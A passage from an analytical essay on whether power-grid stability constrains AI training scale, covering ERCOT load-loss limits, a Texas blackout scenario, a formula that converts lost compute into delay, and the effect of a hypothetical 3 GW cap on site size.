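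Epoch AI's October 2025 article on decentralized training concludes that securing power is a major challenge but is unlikely to slow AI scaling significantly. This conclusion relies heavily on splitting training across sites, so it is sensitive to the uncertain assumption that very large training batches will work well. The article also treats grid stability as one reason to choose smaller sites, but it doesn't estimate how large a site the grid could tolerate.

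### The blackout warning

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues gave a much more alarming view in June 2025, warning that data centers could cause a blackout affecting millions of Americans. They discuss the rapid power swings that training causes, but their main blackout scenario is a sudden loss of load in Texas.

The scenario draws on two ERCOT studies. In the first, a fault in West Texas disconnected at least 1.5 GW of data center load in all four cases, which combined two levels of demand with two levels of tolerance for voltage dips. In the worst case, about 2.5 GW disconnected, which was every data center in West Texas at the time. The second study produced ERCOT's statewide limit on load loss of 2.6 GW, above which frequency would rise past 60.4 Hz, and a limit of 2.0 GW for West Texas.

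The worst case was therefore above the regional limit and just below the statewide one, and data center demand in West Texas was growing quickly. The concern was reasonable. A disconnection on this scale happened in Virginia in July 2026, though on a much larger grid.

Texas has since adopted ride-through requirements that address this danger at new sites, though many older sites are exempt. The warning also doesn't bear directly on the size of one training run, because the risk depends on a region's total vulnerable load, regardless of how many sites share it.

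A blackout could still affect compute forecasts if regulators responded with a long ban on new connections. The outage itself might interrupt training for days, but the ban could delay many sites by months. Neither Epoch AI's 4 to 16 GW forecast nor a simple extrapolation of site sizes includes this possibility.

### Converting lost computing into delay

Splitting or smoothing may leave a developer with slightly less useful computing than it would otherwise have. If computing grows by a factor of g each year and the developer always loses a fraction x, it needs extra time t to catch up with the original level:

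gᵗ = 1 ÷ (1 − x)

t = ln(1 ÷ (1 − x)) ÷ ln(g) years

For a 5% loss and growth of 2.5 times a year:

t = ln(1 ÷ 0.95) ÷ ln(2.5) ≈ 0.056 years, or about 20 days

The table applies the formula to the losses estimated earlier, using three annual growth rates. The 2.5x rate is a cautious assumption, 3.3x is the recent growth in computing at the largest site, and 4.5x is the middle of Epoch AI's range for frontier training.

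| Source of the loss | Computing lost | Delay at g = 2.5 | Delay at g = 3.3 | Delay at g = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's compiler smoothing | 1% | 4 days | 3 days | 2 days |
| Synchronization at every step | 5% | 20 days | 16 days | 12 days |
| Local updates at 2 sites | 13% | 56 days | 43 days | 34 days |
| Local updates at 23 sites | 44% | 234 days | 180 days | 143 days |

The two local-update rows express Epoch AI's penalties of 15% and 80% more computing as the fraction of computing lost. Faster growth shortens the delay because the developer makes up that loss sooner.

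The formula here measures when a developer can first do a training run of a given size, which is usually what matters for forecasts of AI capabilities. The earlier cost comparison instead valued all the work a cluster would do in its lifetime, so a 5% loss over five years counted the same as a three-month delay in opening a site.

The formula can overstate the delay when a loss is temporary. Suppose a site with 40% of a developer's planned computing opens three months late because of a missed stability study deadline. With g at 2.5, the formula gives a delay of 6.7 months, but the actual delay can't exceed three months because the site will be running by then.

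A lasting reduction in compute growth would be more serious than a fixed percentage loss, because the gap would widen every year. If growth fell from 2.5 to 2.3 times a year, the developer would be almost five months behind after four years. Grid stability could slow growth in this way if each new generation of larger sites needed more studies and equipment than the last.

### A hypothetical 3 GW cap

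A hard cap on the size of a site would matter much more. Neither ERCOT nor NERC has such a rule. A cap of 3 GW wouldn't affect any of the five planned sites in the table above, but it could start to constrain developers between 2028 and 2030 if training runs reached the size Epoch AI forecasts.

Without splitting, a developer at the cap could no longer add power to a run. Its computing would grow only as chips became more efficient, at about 1.4 times a year. That figure replaces g in the delay formula:

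delay = ln(planned power ÷ 3 GW) ÷ ln(1.4) years

| Planned run in 2030 | Computing lost under the cap | Delay without splitting | Sites needed for a split run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GW | 25% | 10 months | 2 |
| 8 GW | 63% | 2.9 years | 3 |
| 16 GW | 81% | 5.0 years | 6 |

If training runs also became 15% longer each year, these delays would fall to about 7 months, 2.1 years and 3.5 years. Better algorithms could reduce the computing needed for a given level of capability, but they would also help developers without a cap.

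If developers split training runs across sites, power could keep growing. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, a 5% loss from synchronization would delay each run by about 20 days. If oversized batches wasted another 5%, the delay would be about 41 days. If the developer had to use local updates and needed 50% more computing, which is Epoch AI's estimate for eight sites, the delay would be just over five months. Even that is far shorter than the wait for better chips for an 8 or 16 GW run.

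The cap might also affect only part of a training run. Epoch AI expects that much of the computing in a 10 GW cluster would go to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which are easier to divide between sites. In INTELLECT-2, about 80% of the computing went to generating attempts at problems. At the same proportion, an 8 GW run would need 1.6 GW of closely connected chips, well below the cap, and a 16 GW run would need 3.2 GW, slightly above it.

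Splitting training across sites would be less useful if the cap covered all the sites in a region. The developer would then have to build in another region, or on another grid if the cap covered the whole grid.

These short delays also depend on the other sites and the fiber between them being ready. A developer that discovered the cap only after filling its first 3 GW site might need almost two years to build the next one. Microsoft and other companies that already have several large sites could respond much sooner if their links were fast enough and the other sites had spare chips.
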